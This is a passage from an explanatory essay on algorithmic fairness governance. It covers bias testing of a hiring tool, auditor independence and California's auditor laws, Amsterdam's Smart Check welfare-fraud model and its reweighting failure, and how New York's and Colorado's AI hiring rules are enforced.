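The reviewer has four serious options. The first is to launch on time with a written justification. This would need evidence that people with career breaks do the job less well and that no fairer method would serve the employer equally well, and nobody has evidence of either.

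The employer could also launch on time and have recruiters read the 498 applications that the tool did not recommend. At three minutes each, that would take about 25 hours for a similar batch. The recruiters should not see the tool's scores, because the experiments on biased advice suggest they would tend to follow them.

The third option is to cancel the tool, which makes sense if the vendor cannot find or remove the cause. The fourth is to postpone the launch until the vendor has removed the penalty. If applicants with career breaks did as well as others of the same sex, the ratio would rise to 0.92, so the penalty explains most of the gap.

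The reviewer postpones the launch. The vendor must remove the penalty, and the employer must then repeat the test on applications the vendor has not seen. The tool would also have stayed off if nobody had decided by Monday, because the policy bars launch after a failed test.

Some shortcuts should not be allowed. Recommending eight more women would raise the ratio to 0.80, so somebody may suggest adjusting a few borderline scores. That would produce a pass but leave the penalty in place for the next applicants. Pooling the results with those for another job, or lowering the threshold, would hide the problem in the same way.

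The head of recruitment may object that the current process is worse. If recruiters working without the tool have a ratio of 0.70, postponing the launch keeps applicants in a less fair process for at least three more weeks. This is a good argument for keeping the delay short and starting to test the recruiters too, but a weaker one for launching, because managers have less reason to fix a tool already in use, and the tool could apply the same penalty to every applicant.

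### Who pays the auditor and who sets the test

An employer may hire an outside auditor because its own staff are under pressure to launch. But the employer normally chooses and pays the auditor, who may be lenient in the hope of being hired again. Gerchick and colleagues found an auditor with no published failures, which is consistent with this worry but doesn't show why there were none.

The best evidence on how to pay auditors comes from pollution control. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had chosen and paid their own environmental auditors. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck part of their work. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and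 the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not isolate the effect of payment. An AI regulator could copy the whole arrangement by charging companies a fee and choosing the auditor itself.

An auditor's independence also depends on who sets the audit criteria. If the client chooses the metric, the jobs and the dates, even an honest auditor can give a misleading pass. An auditor may also examine only paperwork, confirming that the employer has a bias-testing policy, a named owner and a complete set of reports, without running the tool. Readers may take such an audit as proof that the tool is fair. To prevent this, the audit report should separate what the auditor tested from what they only read or were told.

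### California's laws on AI auditors

California has begun to regulate AI auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). Both define a "covered AI audit" as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. An audit that reviews only paperwork could therefore meet this definition.

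The first law, AB 1405, requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set up a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or carry out a covered audit without registering. According to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), registered auditors must give the client a report that includes a signed and dated statement that they followed the law. They may not take on an audit if a financial or other relationship would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, and they may not retaliate against whistleblowers on their staff. The public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. Licensed accountants are exempt from some of these rules if they meet certain conditions.

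An earlier draft would have barred auditors from accepting a job with a client for 12 months after the audit. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting one only while they are working on the audit, so an auditor could begin negotiations the day after signing the report.

The second law, SB 813, creates an official designation, "independent verification organization", for auditors with proven expertise. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for it. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets these organizations accept market-rate fees from the companies they assess, but the fee may not depend on the result. A company can still decline to renew the contract of an auditor that fails it.

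SB 813 does not require audits. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit carried out to a standard identified under the law is relevant evidence but does not settle the case. This gives companies some reason to seek audits without giving them immunity.

Legislators weakened the bill in late August by removing a proposed state commission and instructions to develop minimum safety standards. The software trade association BSA welcomed those cuts but still thought a state framework premature. It objected that California was creating its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still in development, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported both laws. BSA is right that auditors need agreed standards, but states can set rules on conflicts of interest before those standards are ready.

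Virginia had already enacted a law on licensing verification organisations in April, according to LegiList's *HB 797* (2026), although Newsom's office called the measures the first of their kind in the country. Illinois went further in one respect. StateScoop reports that a law signed there in July requires major developers of the most advanced AI models to have an independent audit every year. The law does not require employers or ordinary hiring vendors to commission bias audits.

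### The findings against Facebook

Outsiders can sometimes test a system without being hired to, as Global Witness did with Facebook's job advertisements. Two official findings of sex discrimination followed, one by the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights in February 2025 and the other in the French decision of October 2025 described earlier.

Napolitano reports that Facebook's owner, Meta, compared its system to a sports brand that advertises in a sports magazine rather than a gardening one. The comparison is weak because people choose which magazines to read, while a woman who never sees an advertisement for a mechanic's job has not chosen to miss it and probably does not know it exists. Individual complaints were therefore unlikely to reveal the pattern, and finding it took someone with figures for the whole audience.

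The consequences for Meta have been limited. The Dutch institute's rulings are not legally binding, and the French regulator can recommend changes but cannot impose fines. Meta rejected the French decision. Researchers described similar patterns in the United States in 2019, more than five years before an official finding in Europe. The rulings may still help job seekers who sue, and they hold the company that built and ran the delivery system responsible, not the employers who placed neutral advertisements.

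### When developers pass liability to deployers

Responsibility is harder to assign when an employer makes decisions with a tool it bought from a vendor. Rejected applicants will usually bring their claim against the employer, which may then try to recover the money from the vendor. Suppose applicants win £150,000 because the tool penalised career breaks, and the contract limits the vendor's liability to one year's fee of £20,000. The employer has to pay the other £130,000, although only the vendor could have changed the model. The limit also gives a vendor with 200 customers less reason to look for the flaw than if it had to pay for the harm at all of them.

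*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights on 14 September 2026, concluded that large developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability to deployers. Deployers often have less power and fewer resources, and are not in the best position to identify risks. The committee wants responsibility to rest with whoever is best able to prevent the harm. It called for an AI bill, a new regulator, bans on the most dangerous uses and strong penalties for organisations that damage human rights through AI.

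Under the committee's principle, responsibility can fall on the employer rather than the developer, because the employer chooses the job, the cut-off and whether to act on a failed test. If the employer in the earlier example had launched the tool with a ratio of 0.76 and no justification, it would have deserved much of the blame. It would be sensible to hold the vendor responsible for flaws in the model and for what it told customers, and the employer for how it used the tool and what it did with the results.

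Contracts can help if the buyer is strong enough to insist on the right terms. Under the 2023 version of Canada's directive, a department that licenses proprietary software must receive every released version of it. The government must also keep the right to test the system for an audit, investigation or court case, and to let outside experts examine it. A small employer buying a standard product has little chance of negotiating such terms, so it will probably get them only if the law requires vendors to offer them to everyone.

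## One system from principle to decision: Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

Amsterdam tried to apply almost all of these controls to Smart Check (Slimme Check in Dutch), a model that picked out welfare applications for investigation, and then let journalists examine the result. In 2023 Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, asked the city for the model's code and documents, and the city handed them over at once. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that the city could not legally share applicants' records, so it ran Lighthouse's tests itself and returned totals for each group. Lighthouse published its findings in June 2025 with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

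### The aim and the model

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can pass it to investigators, who may demand bank records or visit the applicant's home unannounced. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing, according to a city adviser's figures in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo and Geiger, 2025). In 2019 the city began designing a model, Smart Check, to take over the caseworker's first screening. It wanted fewer investigations, a larger share of them to find errors, and less bias than caseworkers showed.

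The city also presented the model as protection for applicants, who must repay any benefit they should not have received. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes preventing such debts as the main aim. According to a projection in one internal document, the model would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

Officials knew such projects could go badly wrong. The national government had used an algorithm in a crackdown that wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, and the cabinet resigned over it in 2021. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025) examines a 2020 ruling in which a Dutch court found that SyRI, a national system for detecting welfare fraud, violated human rights. In *The Fairness Handbook* (2022), the City of Amsterdam warned its staff that biased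 models can spread harmful patterns on a large scale.

The city trained Smart Check on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 characteristics, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefit claims and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. They chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that lets staff see how much each characteristic raised or lowered a score. Applications scoring above 0.56 went for further checks.

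The label was "investigation-worthy", which the city admitted was open to subjective interpretation. The training data also differed greatly from the people the model would screen. More than half of past cases carried the label, while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the benefit population.

### Choosing who should bear the mistakes

The city measured fairness by the false positive share, which is the number of people the model wrongly flagged divided by everyone in the group. Lighthouse Reports published figures for the original model that show how much depends on this choice:

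| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrong flags as a share of all flags (false discovery rate) | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrong flags as a share of the group (false positive share) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrong flags as a share of people with nothing to investigate (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model was harsher on Dutch applicants by the false discovery rate, because its flags on them were more often wrong, but harsher on non-Dutch applicants by the other three measures. The city rejected the false discovery rate because it thought the measure put too much weight on the efficiency of the predictions. A needless investigation harms the person under suspicion, and the city wanted to spread that harm evenly.

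The reasoning is sound, but the false positive share can hide a difference in the risk of being wrongly flagged. The figures imply that 53% of the Dutch applicants and 40% of the non-Dutch applicants had nothing to investigate. If the city had cut the non-Dutch false positive share to 13.7%, the same as the Dutch share, the model would still have wrongly flagged 34% of the non-Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate, compared with 26% of their Dutch counterparts.

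### The first test and the correction

To test the model, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff then reinvestigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The results, in May 2022, were poor. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

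The city tested its caseworkers for bias in the same way, which organisations rarely do. The caseworkers had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

The team expected the city to cancel the project unless they could correct the model, so they reweighted the training data. In the standard version of this method, each past case gets the weight:

w = P(group) × P(label) / P(group and label)

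The numerator is how common that combination of group and label would be if the two were unrelated, and the denominator is how common it actually is. Take 1,000 invented cases:

| Past cases | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, worth investigating | 400 | 1.08 | 432 |
| Western, not worth investigating | 400 | 0.92 | 368 |
| Non-Western, worth investigating | 140 | 0.77 | 108 |
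| Non-Western, not worth investigating | 60 | 1.53 | 92 |

Before weighting, 50% of the Western cases and 70% of the non-Western cases had the label. After weighting, 54% of each group did, so the model is less likely to learn to associate signs of a foreign background with a problem. Amsterdam's weights went in the same directions.

On past applications, the correction gave Western and non-Western nationals almost the same false positive share, and internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the city had corrected only for nationality, and the bias against men remained. Lighthouse later found that the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants had grown. The gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants had also grown.

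Reweighting can also cause harm that does not appear in ordinary accuracy figures. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) simulated a minority group with a higher base rate than the majority. Reweighting raised the share of the minority's true cases that the model missed from 30.7% to 36.8%, while overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points. If a model misses an error in a welfare application, the applicant may end up with a debt later.

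### Approvals and objections

The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project, but the Participation Council did not. This advisory body of up to 15 people, including benefit recipients and their advocates, first heard about the plan in autumn 2021. In March 2022, two months before the first test results, it told the city to stop. It objected to the use of age and the lack of democratic control, and argued that screening every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

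Arithmetic gives the last objection some support. If 30 of 1,000 applications are fraudulent, a model that catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the rest produces 24 correct flags and 97 wrong ones. The city could answer that it was looking for all serious errors, not just fraud, and that caseworkers made many wrong referrals too.

The city removed age and other variables but carried on. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, told Guo and Geiger that there was "too much emotion" in the council for it ever to agree. Later research suggests that outsiders are poor judges of such objections. *Automatically disadvantaged* (2025), from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, reports surveys of more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain. Benefit recipients were more reluctant than others to accept faster decisions by AI if this meant more wrongful rejections. People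 who did not receive benefits overestimated recipients' trust in AI, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, objected to the correction itself. He warned that equal results by nationality would not guarantee fair treatment of groups such as women with a migration background. City councillors had little chance to object, because they learned of the pilot only in March 2023, the month the city had planned to start it.

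### The pilot

The city used the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications in mid-2023. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, a public list of government algorithms, one employee checked whether a flagged application needed investigating, a second investigated it and a third made the decision. Staff also had training and written instructions meant to prevent automation bias.

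The bias returned in the opposite direction:

| Who or what did the screening | Sex wrongly flagged more often | Nationality wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Women | Dutch |
| Original model, past applications | Men | Non-Dutch |
| Reweighted model, past applications | Men | Almost no difference |
| Reweighted model, pilot | Women | Dutch |

In the pilot, the model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Lighthouse also found that it led to more investigations than the old process and was barely more likely to find applications that deserved investigation.

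The city's account is more favourable. *Slimme Check* (2024), published on the city's research website, openresearch.amsterdam, reports that the model appeared to do better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse based its conclusion on counts for each group that the city supplied, so its conclusion deserves more weight on how many people the model flagged. Comparisons between the model and caseworkers are weaker in both accounts. Lighthouse writes that the model fully replaced caseworkers' screening during the pilot, but Guo and Geiger describe a person reviewing each application in parallel.

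The 22% gap may also be inconclusive. If the model had wrongly flagged 80 of 800 men and 98 of 800 women, chance could explain the difference (z = 1.4). If it had wrongly flagged 160 men and 195 women from the same groups, the gap would still be about 22%, but chance would be an unlikely explanation (z = 2.1).

De Koning's team wanted about 12 more months to improve the model. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot because the city could not be sure it could prevent unintended discrimination. The city council agreed on 17 April 2024. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

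### Why the correction failed on new applicants

The model probably flagged too many people because it had learned from cases in which more than half deserved investigation, so its scores were too high for ordinary applicants. Suppose that half of the training cases and 7% of new applications deserved investigation, and that the scores were accurate on the training data. A new applicant who scored 0.56 would then have only about a 9% chance of deserving investigation. To flag only people whose real chance was at least 56%, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94. Lighthouse thinks a higher threshold could easily have solved this part of the problem.

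Lighthouse did not find a clear cause for the reversal of the bias. Reweighting removes a link between group and label in the old data, but new applicants may not resemble the old ones. Smart Check did not use nationality, so the correction had to work indirectly, by changing how much weight the model gave to things like past addresses. Suppose the corrected model flagged people who had moved often, and they made up 14% of blameless applicants in each group in the old data. If the next intake included more blameless Dutch applicants who had moved often, the same model would wrongly flag more Dutch people. Ionescu and colleagues mention theoretical work suggesting that fairness corrections have less predictable effects when a model does not use the trait in question.

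Chance and the subjective label may also have contributed, since staff could disagree about which flags were wrong. A longer trial in which the model scored applications without affecting them could have helped separate these causes. The city had used that design for its first test, but it put the corrected model into live use before repeating the test on new applicants.

### What each control contributed

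The most useful control was the test on past applications, because it found a serious bias before the model affected anyone. The comparison with caseworkers showed that the existing process was biased too. Only the pilot showed that the correction to the model did not work in practice.

The model was biased by nationality and gender even though both were left out of it. Because the model was explainable, staff could see why an applicant had a high score, but this did not show them that high scores were wrong more often for one group. None of the three approvals stopped the project.

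The human checkpoint probably limited the harm, because the first employee could drop a wrong flag before a full investigation began. But the city also used its staff's judgements to decide which flags were wrong, so the model would have looked more accurate than it was if staff deferred to it.

The city was open about the model, but its records were not fully reliable. When it reran its analysis for Lighthouse, it could not recreate its original split between training and test data, and some results for the corrected model differed from its published bias report by more than rounding could explain. The register entry, last changed in September 2025, lists the model as "Out of use" but still includes the claim that it treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. Outside scrutiny also found that both the original and corrected models were more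 likely to wrongly flag parents. A spokesperson confirmed that the city's bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children.

### Success or a project to refuse

On one reading, the controls worked, because the city set a condition, found it could not meet it, and stopped after nearly 1,600 applications. By contrast, the childcare benefits scandal went on for six years. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, argues that any solution will take trial and error, and that mistakes have to be accepted along the way.

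De Zwart thinks the city should never have started. He told Guo and Geiger that the city had used every responsible-AI tool on "something that is fundamentally a bad idea", arguing that past data cannot justify suspicion of a particular person. Amnesty International wants governments to ban risk-profiling algorithms and public bodies to stop using them before any ban takes effect (Van Trigt, 2026, *Amnesty International*).

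These readings are partly compatible because they concern different decisions. The pilot gave the city good grounds for not releasing the model. Whether to build it depended on need and proportionality, which no bias test could assess. The Participation Council raised that question 20 months before the city stopped, but it could only advise. It got variables removed, yet nobody had to justify the project before continuing. The critics have the better case on this point. Their case for refusing all such models is less secure, because one failed pilot with a badly set threshold does not show that every version would fail.

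Refusal would also have left the caseworkers' bias in place, as stopping did. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, describes the outcome as a decision to return to a process with its own biases. In a 2024 draft letter to councillors, the City of Amsterdam listed its safeguards for human decisions on benefits, including a check of each decision by a second person and an optional course on working without prejudice. The draft's only mention of the caseworkers' results from Smart Check is a note about possibly adding a reference to the pilot analysis. By June 2025 the city had repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias in its welfare process.

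The problem extends beyond Amsterdam. *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that an internal analysis at the UWV, the national benefits agency, found that the agency's fraud unit fined people with non-Dutch surnames more often and more harshly. The UWV's board had the analysis from December 2025, and the minister called for an investigation only after journalists reported it in October 2026.

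## How far practice matches the stated principles

Amsterdam tested its fraud model, compared it with city staff and let journalists examine the results. Few organisations show outsiders that much, so evidence about practice elsewhere is mostly indirect. Researchers interview people who build AI systems, read public code, or check whether companies have published what a law requires.

### What has improved inside companies

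The broadest evidence comes from an August 2026 review by Deng and colleagues. It covers 161 studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, of people who work on AI in industry.

In the early studies, many developers did not see fairness as relevant to their work. Those who tested for bias usually did so on their own initiative or after a public complaint, and some found problems only by chance. Studies from 2023 onwards more often describe regular procedures for fairness testing, sometimes starting before anyone has built a model. Companies have created jobs such as responsible-AI engineer, and a few count good documentation towards staff performance targets. Developers have also begun to use free software toolkits that calculate fairness metrics, which many participants in earlier studies had never heard of.

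The best evidence of growing awareness is a study that interviewed the same 26 people in 2020 and 2023. The interviewees said people around them had come to treat AI ethics as more important. Most other comparisons over time involve different people, so some of the apparent change may be due to who took part. For example, as companies hire more responsible-AI specialists, researchers can recruit more of them, and these specialists are likely to know more about fairness testing than the average engineer.

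### What has not improved

More than 120 of the 161 studies report that people lack the training to do responsible-AI work well, and more than 120 report that companies give it a lower priority than building and launching products. Over 100 describe guidelines and tools that are too general to use in daily work.

Lack of training can undermine bias tests. In interviews published between 2021 and 2025, people who wanted to use fairness toolkits often did not understand the difference between disparate impact and equal opportunity. Even a biased model can easily pass at least one fairness metric, and a 2023 study found that many practitioners ran every metric in a toolkit without knowing what each meant, then picked some to justify their model.

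Testers tend to work to deadlines and budgets set by product teams, which may allow only a superficial check. Managers often resist tests that would delay a launch. Few companies have review boards that could settle such disputes, and those boards often lack clear authority. These problems are worse at start-ups than at large companies, because start-ups have less money and are under more pressure to release a product.

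These findings rest mainly on what people told researchers about their work. Interviews were the main method in 106 of the reviewed studies, with an average of 27 participants, and only two studies ran controlled experiments. The number of studies that mention a problem also does not measure the share of companies that have it.

Most participants were American or European, and only nine studies included anyone from Asia. The review gives conflicting figures for the share of studies with American participants, about 80% in one place and 38% in another. Few studies focused on generative AI. All nine reviewers had published studies of the kind they were reviewing, and five work at Microsoft Research, so they know the field well but did not review it as outsiders.

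### Fairness results that software does not record

Code provides evidence of practice that does not depend on what people say in interviews. In *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications*, Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues (2025) examined 85 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that showed some concern for responsible AI. They looked for code that used specialist software for purposes such as privacy, explanation or fairness. Of the 5,733 uses they found, 5,120 (89.3%) concerned privacy and 118 (2.1%) concerned fairness.

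These counts may exaggerate the difference, since protecting privacy can take many lines of code while calculating a fairness metric can take only one. The projects' logs are more revealing. Developers recorded accuracy and other performance measures, but not fairness metrics. If a hiring tool's log leaves out selection rates by group, an auditor cannot use it to find out when the tool began to treat women differently.

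Nirujan and colleagues, in their November 2026 review, conclude that systems in use may lack the evidence needed to reconstruct their ethical behaviour. This conclusion rests on the GitHub study of open-source projects, which differ from live hiring or lending systems. A bank, for example, may log fairness results that outsiders cannot see. But the 85 projects in the study had already shown an interest in responsible AI, so the typical open-source project probably records even less.

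Recording more would not be enough. Nirujan and colleagues also describe monitoring software that raises so many unexplained alarms that staff ignore it or switch it off.

### What happened when a bias audit became law

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. Because employers must publish their bias audits of automated hiring tools, outsiders ought to be able to count how many comply. Wright and colleagues (2024) tried to do this in *Null Compliance*. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They looked for an audit report and for the notice that tells applicants about the tool.

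| | Employers | With an audit report | With a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both. It would be easy to conclude that most employers were breaking the law, but Wright and colleagues explain why the figures cannot show this. An employer with nothing on its website may:

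- not use a hiring tool of this kind;
- use one without knowing about the law;
- have decided that the law does not cover its tool;
- still be looking for an auditor;
- have an audit but be keeping it private to reduce its legal risk;
- send applicants the notice by email or post;
- have published the documents where few people would find them.

An employer may have lawful or unlawful reasons for not publishing an audit, and an outsider cannot tell which apply. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Of the 267 employers with jobs in the city, 14 had published an audit. The publication rate among employers using a covered tool would be 100% if only those 14 used one, but 10% if 140 did.

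The law makes this worse by letting employers judge how much weight they give a tool's score, which determines whether the law covers them. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One had stopped using its tools for jobs in New York but kept them elsewhere. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) also reported that some employers were avoiding such tools, even though the city was not enforcing the law. The law has changed what some employers do, but this helps applicants only if whatever replaced the tools is fairer.

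Some evidence suggests that employers held back bad results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the reports that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, the threshold under the four-fifths rule. In a companion study, people who work in auditing said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail that rule, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Withholding an audit could make financial sense, because the penalty for one violation, at $1,500 a day, is $547,500 a year, while a published audit might provide evidence for a discrimination case that could cost much more.

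Some employers did publish bad results, such as the low ratios in the audits described earlier. But Gerchick and colleagues, who collected those audits, found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue.

### The State Comptroller's check on the city

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection can demand information that students cannot, but it mostly waited for complaints. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. In December 2025 the Comptroller called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same audits.

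Timko and Schmidt give more detail in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, written for a consultancy that advises employers on such audits. The possible problems concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies had published the results. They were not proven violations, and one company could account for several. All 32 companies had published an audit, which suggests they took the law more seriously than many others. The comparison did not include employers that were covered by the law but published no audit.

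Complaints were a poor way to find those employers. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, 75% of the calls never reached the department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer. Rejected applicants may also not know that software assessed them, so a low number of complaints is not evidence that employers are complying.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But it declined to research why it received so few complaints, to set up a way of finding violations without complaints, or to investigate fully the possible violations the Comptroller had found. Its reassurance is hard to accept because it declined to look for evidence of non-compliance. Wright and colleagues had thought the law gave the department no power to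 investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that it had this power and rarely used it.

Enforcement may become tougher. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's November warning to clients, describes a department with more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division. Sam Levine, its commissioner since early 2026, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine wants to regulate AI mainly by enforcing existing laws. New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) also orders a study of how automated tools affect employees.

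### The city's own AI tools

New York City has had similar trouble with AI in its own agencies. In 2023 the Comptroller examined several of them, including the police and children's services, and found "incomplete and ad hoc approaches" to managing AI. A follow-up published in August 2026 found that the city had only partly carried out the resulting recommendations, according to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026).

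The city had written definitions of AI and preliminary guidance on generative AI, formed a steering committee and begun to assess the risks of its tools. But it had no complete list of the tools its agencies used, no consistent citywide standards and no formal way for the public to raise concerns. Some risk assessments were voluntary, and the city relied on agencies to report their own tools.

The city's technology office points out that its March annual report listed a record number of tools. A longer list is progress, though it could also mean that agencies are using more AI. A new Office of Algorithmic Accountability, due by June 2026, is supposed to assess the tools and handle public complaints. By August, the city had budgeted for six posts but announced nothing further about the office's work.

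### Colorado's change of approach

In 2024 Colorado passed a law to make companies responsible for preventing discrimination by high-risk AI systems, but replaced it before the duties began. The law, Senate Bill 24-205, would have required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable discrimination. Deployers would generally have had to run a risk-management programme, assess each system's impact every year, and tell the attorney general if they discovered that a system had discriminated. The replacement, SB 26-189, relies instead on notice, explanation and human review.

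Supporters of the change can argue that the "reasonable care" standard left companies unsure what the law required. A company could meet one definition of fairness and still be accused of violating another. When Governor Jared Polis signed the 2024 law, he objected that it regulated the results of AI systems regardless of a company's intentions. Existing discrimination law still applies. A regulator can also check more easily whether a company sent a notice on time than whether it took enough care.

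The argument against the change is that the state's AI law no longer requires anyone to look for patterns in a tool's decisions. As with Facebook's job advertisements, a rejected applicant sees only one decision, which cannot show that the tool recommends 38% of women and 50% of men. The new law also relies on the applicant to request a review, although the employer knows far more about the tool.

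In New York, trained students often could not find the notices or make sense of the audits, which supports some of this criticism. Colorado's notices should work better because employers must send an explanation directly to people they reject. Even a perfect explanation does not replace a bias test, but a law could require companies to do both, by calculating selection rates by group and explaining individual decisions. Specifying the calculation would also answer much of the complaint about vagueness.

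### Five explanations for the shortfall

Vague principles may explain part of the gap between principles and practice, but not all of it. In a 2024 survey of more than 1,000 senior executives, cited by Deng and colleagues, organisations struggled to apply published guidelines because these did not match the stages of building a system. But New York's rules contain exact formulas, and the Comptroller still found possible problems in the audits that employers published.

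Others blame **commercial incentives**. The attention given to privacy offers some support for this view, because companies have faced privacy laws for longer than AI laws. Practitioners put privacy first in all four surveys that asked them to rank their concerns, and it also dominated the code that Foalem and colleagues examined. Deng and colleagues describe teams that won support for explaining their models only after customers asked for explanations. But profit cannot explain why city agencies lack a complete list of their own tools.

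**Weak authority** would affect both companies and public bodies. People who find a problem often cannot delay a launch. Amsterdam's Participation Council, for example, could only advise. Many accounts of testers working to product teams' deadlines fit this pattern, but most come from the testers themselves, who may overlook good reasons for a manager's decision.

A lack of tools was a more convincing explanation for the gap between principles and practice in 2019 than it is now. Fairness toolkits are free and widely available, but people still misuse them. Some tasks, such as checking how people labelled the training data, still lack useful software because most toolkits examine only a model's output.

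The harshest explanation is that companies publish principles and run tests to improve their reputation, with no intention of changing a product. Critics call this **ethics washing**. Deng and colleagues cite studies from 2019 and 2024 that describe organisations adopting fairness or transparency tools mainly for public relations. They also cite Lauren Edelman's research on American employers, who responded to discrimination law by creating personnel procedures that courts accepted as evidence of good faith, even when the treatment of workers had not changed. Intent is difficult to prove, though, because a team that sincerely wanted change but lacked the power to make it would leave much the same paperwork.

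### Whether there is a gap at all

All five explanations assume that a principle exists first and practice then falls short of it. The title of a 2025 article, *The Gaps that Never Were*, challenges that assumption. Do-Ngoc and Carmel argue in *Beyond the principle-practice gap* (2026) that people work out what a principle means while building something, and may revise it when they encounter a particular dataset or user. On this view, they start without a finished principle that their practice could fall short of.

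One study was based on interviews with 14 people involved with AI systems meant to combat human trafficking, including police, researchers, company staff and people from organisations that support survivors. The field was a good choice because most people in it care strongly about the same cause, so if they disagree about responsible action, a lack of commitment is unlikely to be the reason.

AI systems may search online advertisements for signs of trafficking. But some supposed signs of forced labour also appear in ordinary job advertisements for migrants. An investigator may worry most about missing a victim, while a support worker may worry more about exposing innocent migrants to the police. A compliance officer may want a score that the company can defend to an auditor. All three could sincerely claim to be protecting vulnerable people and still want different systems.

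Do-Ngoc and Carmel follow a concern through four stages. Someone has to notice it, judge it important, be able to act on it, and get it built into the software or the rules for its use. A concern can disappear at any stage. For instance, a developer may treat the choice of warning signs as a technical matter, so nobody discusses its ethics. Do-Ngoc and Carmel recommend permanent arrangements for bringing affected people's knowledge into design, because an ethics review at the end would come too late to change such choices.

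The study had only 14 participants, 11 of whom the researchers found through professional connections or referrals. It relies on participants' accounts of their work and does not measure whether any system harmed people. Still, it describes a problem that better motives or clearer orders might not solve. Amsterdam's officials had to decide whether fairness meant equal false positive shares or equal false discovery rates, and no published principle specified which.

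The argument is much weaker once somebody has settled what a principle means. An employer that uses a tool covered by New York's law and publishes no audit has broken that law, even if its staff sincerely debated fairness. It therefore makes more sense to measure practice against specific requirements than against words such as "fair". Whether those requirements express the principle well is a separate question, and affected people should have a say in it.

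### What would tell these views apart

The explanations lead to different predictions about what would improve practice:

| If the main cause is | Practice should improve most when |
|---|---|
| Vague principles | Teams get a specific requirement, with the same budget and authority as before |
| Missing tools or skills | Teams get suitable software and training |
| Weak authority | The person responsible for a test can block a launch |
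| Commercial incentives | Penalties rise, or customers refuse to buy untested systems |
| Image-making | An outsider chooses the tests and publishes the results |
| Different professional judgements | Everyone involved, including affected people, agrees what counts as harm before work begins |

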